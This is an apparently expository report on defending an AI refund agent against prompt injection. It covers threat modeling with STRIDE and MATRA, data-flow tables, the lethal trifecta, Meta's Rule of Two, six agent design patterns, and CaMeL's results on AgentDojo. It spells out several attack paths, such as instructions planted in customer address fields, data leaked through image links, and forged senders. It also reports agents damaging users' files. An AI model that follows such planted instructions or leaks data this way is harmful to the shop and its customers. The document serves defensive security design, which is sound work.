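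The second layer uses models to handle what the rules can't. Developers train the main model on examples of attacks, smaller models check for signs of manipulation, and another model may predict whether a plan will end badly. Díaz and colleagues accept that new attacks can get past all of these defenses, and consider the defenses inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions.

The two positions are closer than the slogan suggests. Both call for enforced limits on the most dangerous actions and for a person to confirm those actions. They differ over harm that stays within the limits, such as the $400 refund for a lamp that never broke. In such cases the shop must rely on a model's judgment, rely on a person's or accept the loss. Rittenhouse and Johnson are right that a model shouldn't make the final decision on an irreversible action, but their slogan, taken literally, would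 rule out a control that has done much better than people in at least one large test.

### How reliable human approval is

That test comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to require users' approval for most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they do object to some kinds of request.

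The stronger evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. A model-based classifier, which judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

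The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing to lose, so the experiment may understate how carefully people protect their own systems. Anthropic also published it to justify making the classifier the default in its product. Its earlier test was less favorable to the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real use. In most of these misses, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

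Adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little in the experiment. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. That is about 5%, well below their overall catch rate of 13.6%, which suggests that people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

The table applies the weaker form of the theorem to these rates, using Nagaraj and Lee's example. Spotting a dangerous command is a different task from spotting a false transfer, so the figures only illustrate how reliable a reviewer would need to be.

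| Review before the transfer | Share blocked | Minimum expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $29,700 |
| Paid testers | 13.6% | $25,700 |
| Classifier | 89.0% | $3,300 |
| Classifier and testers | 89.6% | $3,100 |
| Rate needed for the $2,500 limit | 91.6% | $2,500 |

Fatigue also leads people to switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request did not make the command's effect clear.

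Better information helps people judge unclear requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 actions each. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who sees only the last step.

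With a conventional request, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. A fourth version presented the same facts as the log but stated their combined consequence in one place, and participants approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher for the fourth version. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional request and 33 seconds with the consequence statement.

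Asking people to set rules in advance might avoid fatigue. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action separately. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

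The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but they also let more unwanted actions through, about 60% compared with 40%. They failed mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

The shop can avoid some of these problems by letting code handle refunds that pass every check and requesting approval only when the total for a case exceeds $500. If a supervisor had to approve each of 300 refund cases a day, they would soon be in the range where Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of bad requests. Each approval request should show the order price, the earlier refunds and the recipient, all taken from the shop's records, because a hijacked agent's explanation could mislead the supervisor. The payment software should accept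 only the exact amount and recipient that the supervisor approved. The shop could also insert an occasional fake bad request to measure how many its supervisors catch, which would give it its own value for *q*.

### The order of measures in the EU AI Act

Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act puts risk measures for high-risk systems in an order. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must ensure:

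1. elimination or reduction of risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible;
2. where appropriate, mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate;
3. information for deployers (the organizations that use the system) and, where appropriate, training.

The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, must be acceptable. The Act doesn't set a number for this, so a provider that wanted one would have to choose its own, such as *B*.

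This order does not match prevention, detection and reversal exactly. The first step covers only prevention built into the design, such as leaving out a dangerous tool. The second can include all three kinds of control, from a fraud check before payment to a procedure for recalling money. Human approval belongs mostly to the second step but depends on the third, because an untrained approver may not know what a suspicious request looks like.

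The refund agent isn't on the high-risk list, so the shop has no duty to follow this order, but the order is sensible. The shop would first remove the agent's ability to email arbitrary addresses, which eliminates the risk of harm that no alert or recall could undo. It would then add the limit on total refunds, the approval step and the alerts. It would train the supervisors last, and it shouldn't rely on that training to make up for an email tool that can still send to anyone.

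## What a security review at the design stage examines

A design-stage review is meant to catch problems such as the refund agent's open email tool while the agent is still a plan. Reviewers start from a description of the agent's task, data, tools, permissions and planned controls. They then ask what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) takes these four questions from the security specialist Adam Shostack.

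Reviewers record their findings in a threat model, which describes what an attacker could want, where they could get in and what would stop them. The review should also produce a table of permissions, a list of controls with an owner for each, a record of the residual risk, and a decision to approve the design, approve it with conditions or send it back. If reviewers cannot send a design back, a team with a launch date may ignore their advice.

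People sometimes confuse this review with a compliance checklist, a code review or a penetration test. The open email tool would fare differently in each:

| Activity | Material | Likely result for the open email tool |
|---|---|---|
| Design-stage review | The plan | Reviewers see a way for stolen data to leave, and can refuse the design |
| Compliance checklist | Evidence that required controls exist | The auditor objects only if the list has a rule about recipients |
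| Code review | The source code | The reviewer may find no fault, because the code sends email exactly as planned |
| Penetration test | The running system | A tester may steal data through it, but the shop has already built it |

### From Saltzer and Schroeder to Microsoft's AI process

The ideas behind such a review long predate AI agents. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for designing systems that protect information. These include least privilege; fail-safe defaults, the principle behind default-deny; and complete mediation, which requires a check on every access so that an old approval can't be reused.

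Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) builds security work into each stage of making software, and threat modeling is its main tool for examining designs. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Secure Software Development* (2024), a company-wide security effort that began in 2002 led to the SDL in 2004.

Microsoft (2026) extended the SDL to AI in February. It argued that older threat models overlook attacks such as prompt injection because they assume clear boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of a system. The extension covers threat modeling, monitoring, memory protection, agents' identities and access rights, model release, and shutdown mechanisms. Microsoft doesn't want engineers to treat the requirements as a checklist, because AI systems vary too much for one list to fit them all. This flexibility makes audits harder than they are with a fixed baseline.

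Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to start by mapping where untrusted data enters, deciding what the system must never do, and planning how to detect and respond to failures. It also advises ranking threats by impact rather than by impact times likelihood, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions can occur thousands of times a day in a very large product. Teams would use likelihood only to choose the response, such as human handling for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones.

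The shop handles 300 cases a day, far below that scale, so a one-in-a-million accident would happen about once in nine years. But an attacker who discovers which email triggers the failure can send it every day, so the advice also applies to attacks on a small shop.

### Listing the refund agent's assets and tools

The reviewers begin with what the shop has to protect:

- its money;
- customers' names, addresses and orders;
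- the credentials for the payment system, database and mail server;
- customers' trust in email that comes from the shop;
- a refund service that keeps working.

Microsoft warns that teams often neglect abstract assets such as trust, although damage to them can last longest. Trust matters here because an attacker who controls the agent can write to people in the shop's name.

The agent has tools for looking up orders, paying refunds and sending email, and it also reads the inbox. Reviewers can use this list of tools and inputs to write down what the agent must never do: refund more than a customer spent, write to anyone but the customer in the case, or change its own limits.

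### Drawing the data flows and marking untrusted text

Next, the reviewers draw a data flow diagram, which shows the people, programs and data stores in a system and what passes between them. The table lists the refund agent's flows. The last column marks the flows that contain text from an outsider or could be influenced by it.

| Flow | From | To | Content | Outsider's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
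| 1 | The public | Mail server | Email | Yes |
| 2 | Mail server | Agent's software | Email | Yes |
| 3 | Agent's software | Model | Prompt | Yes |
| 4 | Model | Agent's software | Tool call | Yes |
| 5 | Agent's software | Order database | Order to look up | Yes |
| 6 | Order database | Agent's software | Order, name and address | Yes |
| 7 | Agent's software | Payment system | Refund | Yes |
| 8 | Payment system | Agent's software | Confirmation number | No |
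| 9 | Agent's software | Mail server | Recipient and message | Yes |
| 10 | Mail server | The public | Message | Yes |
| 11 | Supervisor | Agent's software | Halt | No |

A stranger's words can affect nine of the eleven flows. Once the model has read the email in flow 3, the reviewers have to treat every tool call as something the stranger might have chosen.

Flow 6 includes names and addresses that customers typed themselves, a risk that is easy to overlook because the data comes from the shop's own database. An attacker could order a cheap item, put an instruction to the model in the second address line, and then send a harmless-looking email about the order. A filter that scans only incoming email would miss the attack.

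An attacker's text can't spread much beyond the case, because the agent keeps no memory between sessions and has no tool for changing the database. But the agent can include that text in an email, and a quoted reply can then bring it into another case.

### Finding threats with STRIDE

A diagram shows where to look, and STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, suggests what to look for. Its name comes from six kinds of threat:

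- **spoofing**, or posing as another person or program;
- **tampering** with data or software;
- **repudiation**, or denying an action one has taken;
- **information disclosure**;
- **denial of service**, or making a system unavailable;
- **elevation of privilege**, or gaining access that one should not have.

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, explains which of the six kinds of threat apply to each part of a diagram. Analysts check outside parties for spoofing and repudiation. They check data flows and stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and they check programs for all six.

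The refund agent's diagram has two outside parties (the public and the supervisor), four programs (the agent's software, the model, the payment system and the mail server), one database and eleven flows. The number of combinations to consider is

2 × 2 + 4 × 6 + 1 × 3 + 11 × 3 = 64

Many of these questions take only a moment to answer, such as whether someone could tamper with a confirmation number, and analysts can treat similar flows together. Still, people find the method slow because even an agent this small requires 64 questions. Prompt injection also isn't one of the named categories, so a reviewer has to know about it already to record it under one of them, such as elevation of privilege.

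### Attack paths, controls and owners

The reviewers then turn the threats into attack paths, each of which runs from an entry point to a harm. Each path needs a control and a person responsible for that control. The last column of the table records the residual risk.

| Attack path | Control | Owner | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction → repeated refunds | Transaction controller refunds each order once, up to its price | Payments lead | A customer lies about a real order |
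| Planted instruction → lookups of other customers → addresses sent out | Lookups only of the sender's own orders, backed by the address allow-list | Database lead | A bug in the code that matches senders to orders |
| Planted instruction → harmful link sent in the shop's name | Plain-text email without links, only to the address on file | Mail lead | A false promise in plain words |
| Forged sender → refund on someone else's order | Refunds only to the original payment method, replies only to the address on file | Payments lead | Refunds that nobody asked for |
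| Flood of email → customers wait | Daily limit on cases per sender, with staff ready to take over | Customer service lead | Slower service |
| No attacker: the model refunds the wrong item | Transaction controller, and a supervisor's approval above $500 per case | Customer service lead | Small mistakes within the limits |

Writing out the second path exposes a weakness in the shop's earlier plan to allow lookups only for the order in the current case. If the model reads the order number from the email, the attacker can choose which order it looks up. Ordinary code therefore has to check that the sender's email address matches the one on the order before it returns anything.

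The fourth path exists because senders can forge their addresses. The forger wouldn't receive the reply or the money, but could still trigger refunds to people who never complained, and the shop would then have to ask for the money back.

These controls greatly reduce what a thief can gain. In the original design, one hijacked case could cost the shop $6,000. With the transaction controller, an attacker who has bought a $60 lamp can get back $60. A dishonest customer could already do that by lying to a human employee, so the shop may decide to accept this risk. As with a waived control, the person who accepts the risk should sign the record and set a date to review it.

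### The permission table

The permission table turns these decisions into instructions for the developers:

| Operation | Original plan | Approved design | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Any customer email | Only messages in the current case, always as untrusted text | Agent's software |
| Look up an order | Any order or address | Only orders that match the sender's address | Order lookup tool |
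| Pay a refund | Up to $500 per refund without approval | Agent proposes, controller checks and pays; a supervisor approves once a case exceeds $500 | Transaction controller |
| Send email | Any address | Address on file for the order, in plain text without links | Mail tool |
| Keep memory | Within a session | Within a case, then erased | Agent's software |
| Make tool calls | 12 per case | 12 per case | Agent's software |
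| Change limits, the allow-list or logs | Not mentioned | Never | Separate credentials that the agent doesn't have |

All of these are rule-enforced controls except treating email as untrusted text. Software can label the text, but the model may still follow instructions in it. The controls in the other rows limit the damage when that happens. A different agent design could prevent the model that reads the email from choosing actions.

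The original plan didn't mention the item in the last row. Without it, a developer might give the agent an administrator's credentials for convenience, and the agent could then change the rules in every other row.

### What MATRA found in OpenClaw

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) adds scores to this kind of analysis. In its four stages, analysts describe the system and its assets, rate the harm that compromising each asset would cause, draw attack trees and calculate the risk.

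An attack tree has a harm at the top, such as the theft of customer data. Below it are the objectives an attacker must achieve, here taking control of the model and getting the data out. Below each objective are the possible routes to it. An attacker needs only one route to each objective but has to achieve every objective. Van hamme and colleagues therefore take the most likely route for each objective, and then the least likely objective:

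likelihood of harm = min over objectives (max over routes)

Likelihood and impact are each rated low (1), moderate (2) or high (3). The risk table multiplies the two scores to give a risk score from 1 to 9.

They applied the method to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In their scenario, a developer runs a booking website alone and lets OpenClaw answer customers' email. The agent can run commands, browse the web, send messages and query the live customer database. The analysis found seven assets and nine harmful outcomes, eight of them with high impact. It scored three of the outcomes in detail:

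| Harm | Cause | Controls | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data | Malicious customer | Sandbox without network access | 9 | 9 |
| Theft of customer data | Malicious customer | Sandbox, email allow-list and removal of data-carrying links | 9 | 3 |
| Overloaded booking site | Competitor | Limits on database queries | 9 | 3 |
| Corrupted booking records | The model's own mistake | Read-only database access | 6 | 3 |

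The sandbox alone didn't lower the score for data theft. It cut off network access for commands, but the messaging tool ran outside it, so the agent could still email the data. The agent could also put the data into the web address of an image in its reply to the developer, and the chat app would send the data to the attacker's server when it automatically fetched the image. Some email programs load images too, so the refund agent's permission table allows only plain text.

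The agent can corrupt the booking records even without an attacker. If the developer asks it to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days and it writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid", it will also cancel paid bookings and trigger mistaken refunds. The paper suggests read-only access, which would prevent this but would also prevent the agent from doing what the developer asked. The paper also suggests holding each change until a person confirms it, which would still let the agent cancel bookings.

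In all the data-theft configurations, an attacker's likelihood of taking control of the model stayed high because the agent has to read customers' email. The improvement came entirely from blocking the routes by which data could leave. The refund agent's original design would also score 9 for stolen addresses if the shop rated that harm as high impact. The approved design could reduce that score to 3, the lowest possible for a high-impact harm under this method.

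The formula can underestimate or overestimate risk. If there are three independent ways to get data out and each works 30% of the time, an attacker who tries all three succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but the formula gives 30% because it counts only the best single route. If an attack needs two independent steps that each work half the time, it succeeds 25% of the time, but the formula gives 50%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that they may underestimate the risk when several moderate routes interact, and recommend looking at all the routes as well as the easiest one.

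The scores come from expert judgment. Van hamme and colleagues did not attack a running copy of OpenClaw to test whether the risk fell from 9 to 3. The finding about the system's structure is more reliable because anyone can check on a diagram that the sandbox's rules don't apply to a tool outside it.

### What the six agencies ask of designers

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies can help reviewers look for gaps. It illustrates each of its five risk categories with a scenario, which suggests a question about the refund agent:

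| Category | Scenario | Question for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has much more access than it needs | Which permissions could the agent lose? |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on old permission checks, and an attacker moves from it to the agents that handle billing and refunds | Does each refund get a fresh check? |
| Behavior | An agent installs a security update and, on a malicious insider's request, deletes the firewall logs too | Can anyone talk the agent into extra tasks? |
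| Structure | Agents pass unclear tasks around until one picks a malicious tool | Could someone add a tool or agent without a review? |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment, and nobody can tell which caused an error | Can staff trace each refund to an email and an approval? |

Under the guidance, designers should decide which sources in the prompt to trust more, add points where people can approve or interrupt the work, and define the permitted sequence of steps in advance. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, so that other systems can distinguish it from other agents and refuse its requests. Controls should overlap, and credentials should expire when the job is done.

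The agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading rules out the refund agent, which handles money and addresses and is still medium risk under the TrustX rule even with its restrictions. But the same guidance recommends approval by several agents and a person for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. The two recommendations are more consistent if the first covers only what an agent may do alone. The shop could then let the agent gather the facts and propose a refund, and have staff release the money until the shop has more experience with the system.

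The task might not need an agent. The guidance tells organizations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping the task. A web form with fixed rules could refund an order that the courier has marked as lost, and no email could make it do anything else. Reviewers who start by asking which tools the agent should have may never consider doing without one.

### Which documents the review should leave behind

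*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the required documents in more detail. It divides an agent's life into six phases: specification, design, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. A project must pass a "trust gate" after each phase, and one that fails goes back for revision. The first two phases cover most of what a design-stage review would examine. The table compares the documents from those two phases with what the shop has so far.

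| Document | Phase | The shop's version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Specification | Risk level and individual scores |
| Principal-hierarchy document | Specification | Missing: who may instruct the agent, and who prevails in a conflict |
| Threat model | Specification | Data flows and attack paths |
| Compliance checklist | Specification | Notice that customers are dealing with an AI; other duties still to check |
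| Architecture specification | Design | Partial: data flows, but no full technical plan |
| Tool-permission matrix | Design | Permission table |
| Memory-governance policy | Design | Erase memory after each case |
| Oversight plan | Design | Approval above $500, and a supervisor who can halt the agent |
| Privacy-impact assessment | Design | Missing |

The missing principal-hierarchy document could matter in practice. If a customer demands a refund, the policy forbids it and a supervisor writes that the agent should make an exception, the developers need to know who has the authority to decide and how the software can verify it.

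Syed and colleagues require a register of residual risks only in the evaluation phase, after security testing. The shop should start one earlier, because its managers already accept some risks when they approve the design. Testers can correct the entries later.

The paper's example medical agent writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Its permissions are similar to those of the restricted refund agent. It can read patient data and write drafts, but a doctor must review each note before it becomes final.

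Syed and colleagues ask for more evidence as the risk rises, from a light self-assessment for low-risk agents to independent red teaming for critical ones. They point out that two established frameworks, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, don't explicitly call for threat models or tool permissions specific to agents. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework makes agents safer.

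The guidance also differs on when to write the threat model. Syed and colleagues want it written before the team selects an architecture. The six agencies tell designers to understand threats early, but put their detailed advice on threat modeling under deployment. Scandariato and colleagues argue that analysts need at least a rough design, because threats depend on where data is stored and how it moves. The refund agent example supports their view, since nobody could have found the danger in flow 6 without knowing that the agent reads customer-written fields from the database. A sensible compromise is to write the threat model with the first sketch of the design and revise it whenever the tools or data flows change.

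### How many threats reviewers miss

Even a careful threat model is likely to be incomplete. Scandariato and colleagues measured this with 57 master's students in computer science, who used STRIDE to analyze a digital publishing system. Two of the authors decided which threats in Microsoft's catalog applied, and compared them with the students' reports. They calculated two figures:

precision = correct threats / all reported threats

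recall = correct threats / (correct threats + missed threats)

In the first two years, ten teams had an average precision of 0.81 and recall of 0.36, meaning that about a fifth of the threats they reported were wrong and they missed almost two-thirds of those they should have found. Four teams in the third year analyzed a version with more security features and did slightly worse, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31.

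Teams' results varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 of 55 threats but also reported 15 wrong ones, while another found 8 of 60. Teams that spent more time didn't reliably find more correct threats. In the first two years, teams found an average of 1.8 correct threats per hour, not counting the time they spent writing them up.

Professionals might do better than students, but these students had three lectures on the subject, and the paper cites a report that most practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours of training. A more serious limitation is that the study measured the share of a catalog's threats that the students found, which doesn't show how many of the missed threats were important or how many real threats the catalog left out. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether another method would have found more.

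Controlled experiments have so far produced more evidence on false alarms than on missed threats. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared the speed and precision of teams that examined a diagram one element at a time with those of teams that examined one interaction at a time. It did not measure how many threats they missed. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat* (2024), the teams that worked by interaction did better, but the differences were not statistically significant. Reviewers therefore have little reason to worry about which variant they use.

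A threat can also be too vague to be useful. In the industrial case study *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), one team used STRIDE and another used a variant that concentrates on fewer threats. The STRIDE team recorded 27 threats and the other team 13. Neither team recorded any that were wrong, but 15 of the STRIDE team's threats had too little detail for the researchers to judge. For example, the team wrote that a phone could be hacked but not how. That left the STRIDE team with 12 usable threats, one fewer than the other team. With only one team per method, the comparison is weak evidence about the methods, but it is a good reason to write each threat as a path from the attacker's point of entry to the harm.

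Language models may eventually help with design reviews. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for reliable threat modeling. Some of the models were small, and sorting known threats is a narrower task than finding new ones in a design, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest current models could add to a review. In April 2026 Microsoft announced plans to use advanced AI models within its Security Development Lifecycle to find vulnerabilities.

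The shop could also find more threats by adding a second group of reviewers. If each group independently found 36% of the threats, two would find 1 − 0.64², or about 59%, and three would find about 74%. Real groups would gain less, because they tend to overlook the same threats. The students, for instance, missed denial-of-service threats most often. A second group could add more if it started from something different, such as the permission table instead of the diagram.

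A threat that the reviewers miss does less harm where a limit such as the address allow-list already applies. A tool or data flow missing from the diagram is more dangerous, because the reviewers will not have set any limits on it. Someone should therefore compare the diagram with the finished agent's tools and credentials before launch.

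## Agent designs that limit the damage from prompt injection

Under the approved permission table, the refund agent has access to far less money and data than before, but the model that reads a stranger's email still chooses each action. Several published designs change this. Their designers assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, so they arrange its data and permissions to limit the damage.

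*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) sets the goal that once a model has read untrusted text, that text should have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The model's output also has to be harmless, so it shouldn't carry stolen data in a link or mislead another agent that reads it later.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

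Two short rules help designers spot a dangerous agent. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", published the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images an attacker could control;
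- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

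To change state is to perform a write action, such as paying a refund. The two rules overlap, but Meta's covers more kinds of harm and allows an exception:

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Theft of private data | The most serious results of prompt injection, including unwanted actions |
| Access that counts | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| Outward reach that counts | Ways to send data out | Ways to send data out or change state |
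| If an agent has all three | Avoid the combination | Require human approval or another reliable check |

The refund agent has all three properties under either rule. It can't drop A, because its job is to read email from strangers, or B, because it needs access to the orders it refunds, so the shop has to restrict C. In Meta's example of an email assistant, the developer satisfies the rule by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft. The shop's address allow-list restricts the refund agent's email in the same way. For refunds, a supervisor can't check 300 cases a day very carefully, so the shop would have to argue that its transaction controller is "another reliable means of validation". That argument seems fair, because the controller compares every refund with the order record.

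Some products already follow the rule in part. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's credentials and so loses most of its access to private data and sensitive systems (B). Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, praised this mode. He also tested "watch mode", which should pause the agent when the user leaves a tab containing a sensitive site, but neither GitHub nor a bank's website seemed to trigger it.

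### An agent without private data

Suppose the shop removes the refund agent's order lookup. The agent now sees no customer records and refunds whatever order number an email mentions. The trifecta no longer applies because there is no private data to steal, but an attacker could still take $6,000 in a single case. The Rule of Two covers this attack only if the payment system counts as a "sensitive system" under B.

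Willison raised this kind of case against Meta's original diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe". He pointed out that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system. He explained that an agent without B may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to the user's security, such as a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

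On Ayzenberg's reading, the refund agent without lookups still has all three properties. But someone must first decide which systems matter. For example, an agent that replies to public comments from the shop's social media account reads only public information, so a team could easily conclude that it lacks B, even though an attacker could make it post a scam link to every follower. To classify the account correctly, the team has to ask what an attacker could do with it, which is most of the analysis the rule was supposed to save. The rule is therefore more useful for quickly checking a list of harms than for replacing one.

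Meta also warns that an agent can satisfy the rule and still make mistakes or have excessive privileges. An agent with only B and C could cancel the wrong bookings without reading any text from an attacker.

### Six design patterns

The two rules identify a dangerous combination, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for building an agent without it. They doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models, so each pattern limits the agent's freedom.

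In the *action-selector* pattern, the model translates a request into one of several actions that developers wrote in advance, and it doesn't receive the results. A customer service bot, for example, might only be able to retrieve a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password settings. Instructions hidden in the shop's data can't hijack the model because it never receives that data.

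A *plan-then-execute* agent commits to a list of tool calls before it receives any data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. A calendar entry planted by an attacker can change the text of that email but can't make the agent send a second one.

The *map-reduce* pattern suits tasks that involve many documents. A separate model, without dangerous tools, reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as whether it is an invoice. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers. In the earlier CV scorer example, a candidate's hidden instruction could still raise that candidate's score but not lower anyone else's.

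Willison proposed the *dual LLM* pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and uses tools, and a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. The software stores the quarantined model's answer in a named variable. The privileged model never sees what the variable contains, so instructions hidden there can't reach it. The privileged model can still use the variable, for example by telling the software to send an email to the address stored in it.

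In the *code-then-execute* pattern, the planning model writes a complete program that can call tools and pass untrusted text to quarantined models. Unlike a simple list of steps, a program can include loops and conditions.

The last pattern, *context minimization*, deals with a hostile user. For example, a user might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system first turns the message into a database query. It then deletes the message, including the discount instruction, from the prompt before the model writes its reply.

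| Pattern | What an attacker's text can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | In the request, select the wrong action from the list | Requests that nobody foresaw |
| Plan-then-execute | Change the content of a planned step | Steps that depend on what the agent finds |
| Map-reduce | Distort the answer about its own document | Tasks that require reading documents together |
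| Dual LLM | Falsify a value, such as an address | A planner that can respond to what the text means |
| Code-then-execute | Falsify a value or the text of a message | Tasks whose steps the planner can't foresee |
| Context minimization | Survive in the query made from the request | Replies that pick up details of the request |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect most applications to need several patterns. They compare designs for ten applications by argument, without attacking running systems. Khoo and colleagues count the patterns among proposals they consider either too narrow or too high-level for organizations to put into practice. That criticism is fair for a governance team with dozens of different agents, but the patterns are specific enough to help a developer with one agent and three tools rule designs in or out.

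### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", is a working code-then-execute system. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), from Google DeepMind. It fixes a weakness in the dual LLM pattern, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

In the example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. Under the dual LLM pattern, the planning model never reads the notes, so nobody can use them to change the plan. But an attacker who can write in the notes can trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. The plan then runs unchanged and sends the document to the attacker.

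Suppose a user asks CaMeL to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL keeps track of where the address came from to guard against prompt injection.

1. The planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
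2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it where the planning model can't see it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and must return an email address. A paragraph of instructions would fail this format check, though an attacker's address would pass.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. These tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. Because the address came from the email, it inherits the email's untrusted status.
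5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks that tool's policy against the values and their tags. It may always fetch the latest email, but it may send a message only to a trusted recipient. If the address isn't one, it can ask the user.

The fixed program and the policies protect against different attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the program's contribution as control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which branch runs, but it can't add a tool call that the program doesn't contain. The policies protect against attacks that don't change the program but falsify a value inside it, as the attacker did with Bob's address. Both are rule-enforced controls, so they still hold if an attacker fully controls the quarantined model.

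The planning model has to write code for data it hasn't seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add an exact description of each tool's output before CaMeL worked well in their tests. An ordinary agent doesn't need these descriptions because it can look at the output and adapt.

The tags also miss information that leaks without appearing in any value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a program that reads a secret number and visits a web page that many times. The program never sends the number anywhere, but whoever runs the website can learn it by counting the visits.

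### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with email, banking, Slack and travel tools. It has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals. A test places an injection in data the agent will read, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

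CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in its developers' evaluation, according to Tallam and Miller. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that two injections were counted as successful in the same evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a document, which the attacker had written. Debenedetti and colleagues considered this attack outside CaMeL's scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counted this as a successful injection because it checks the reply for certain text.

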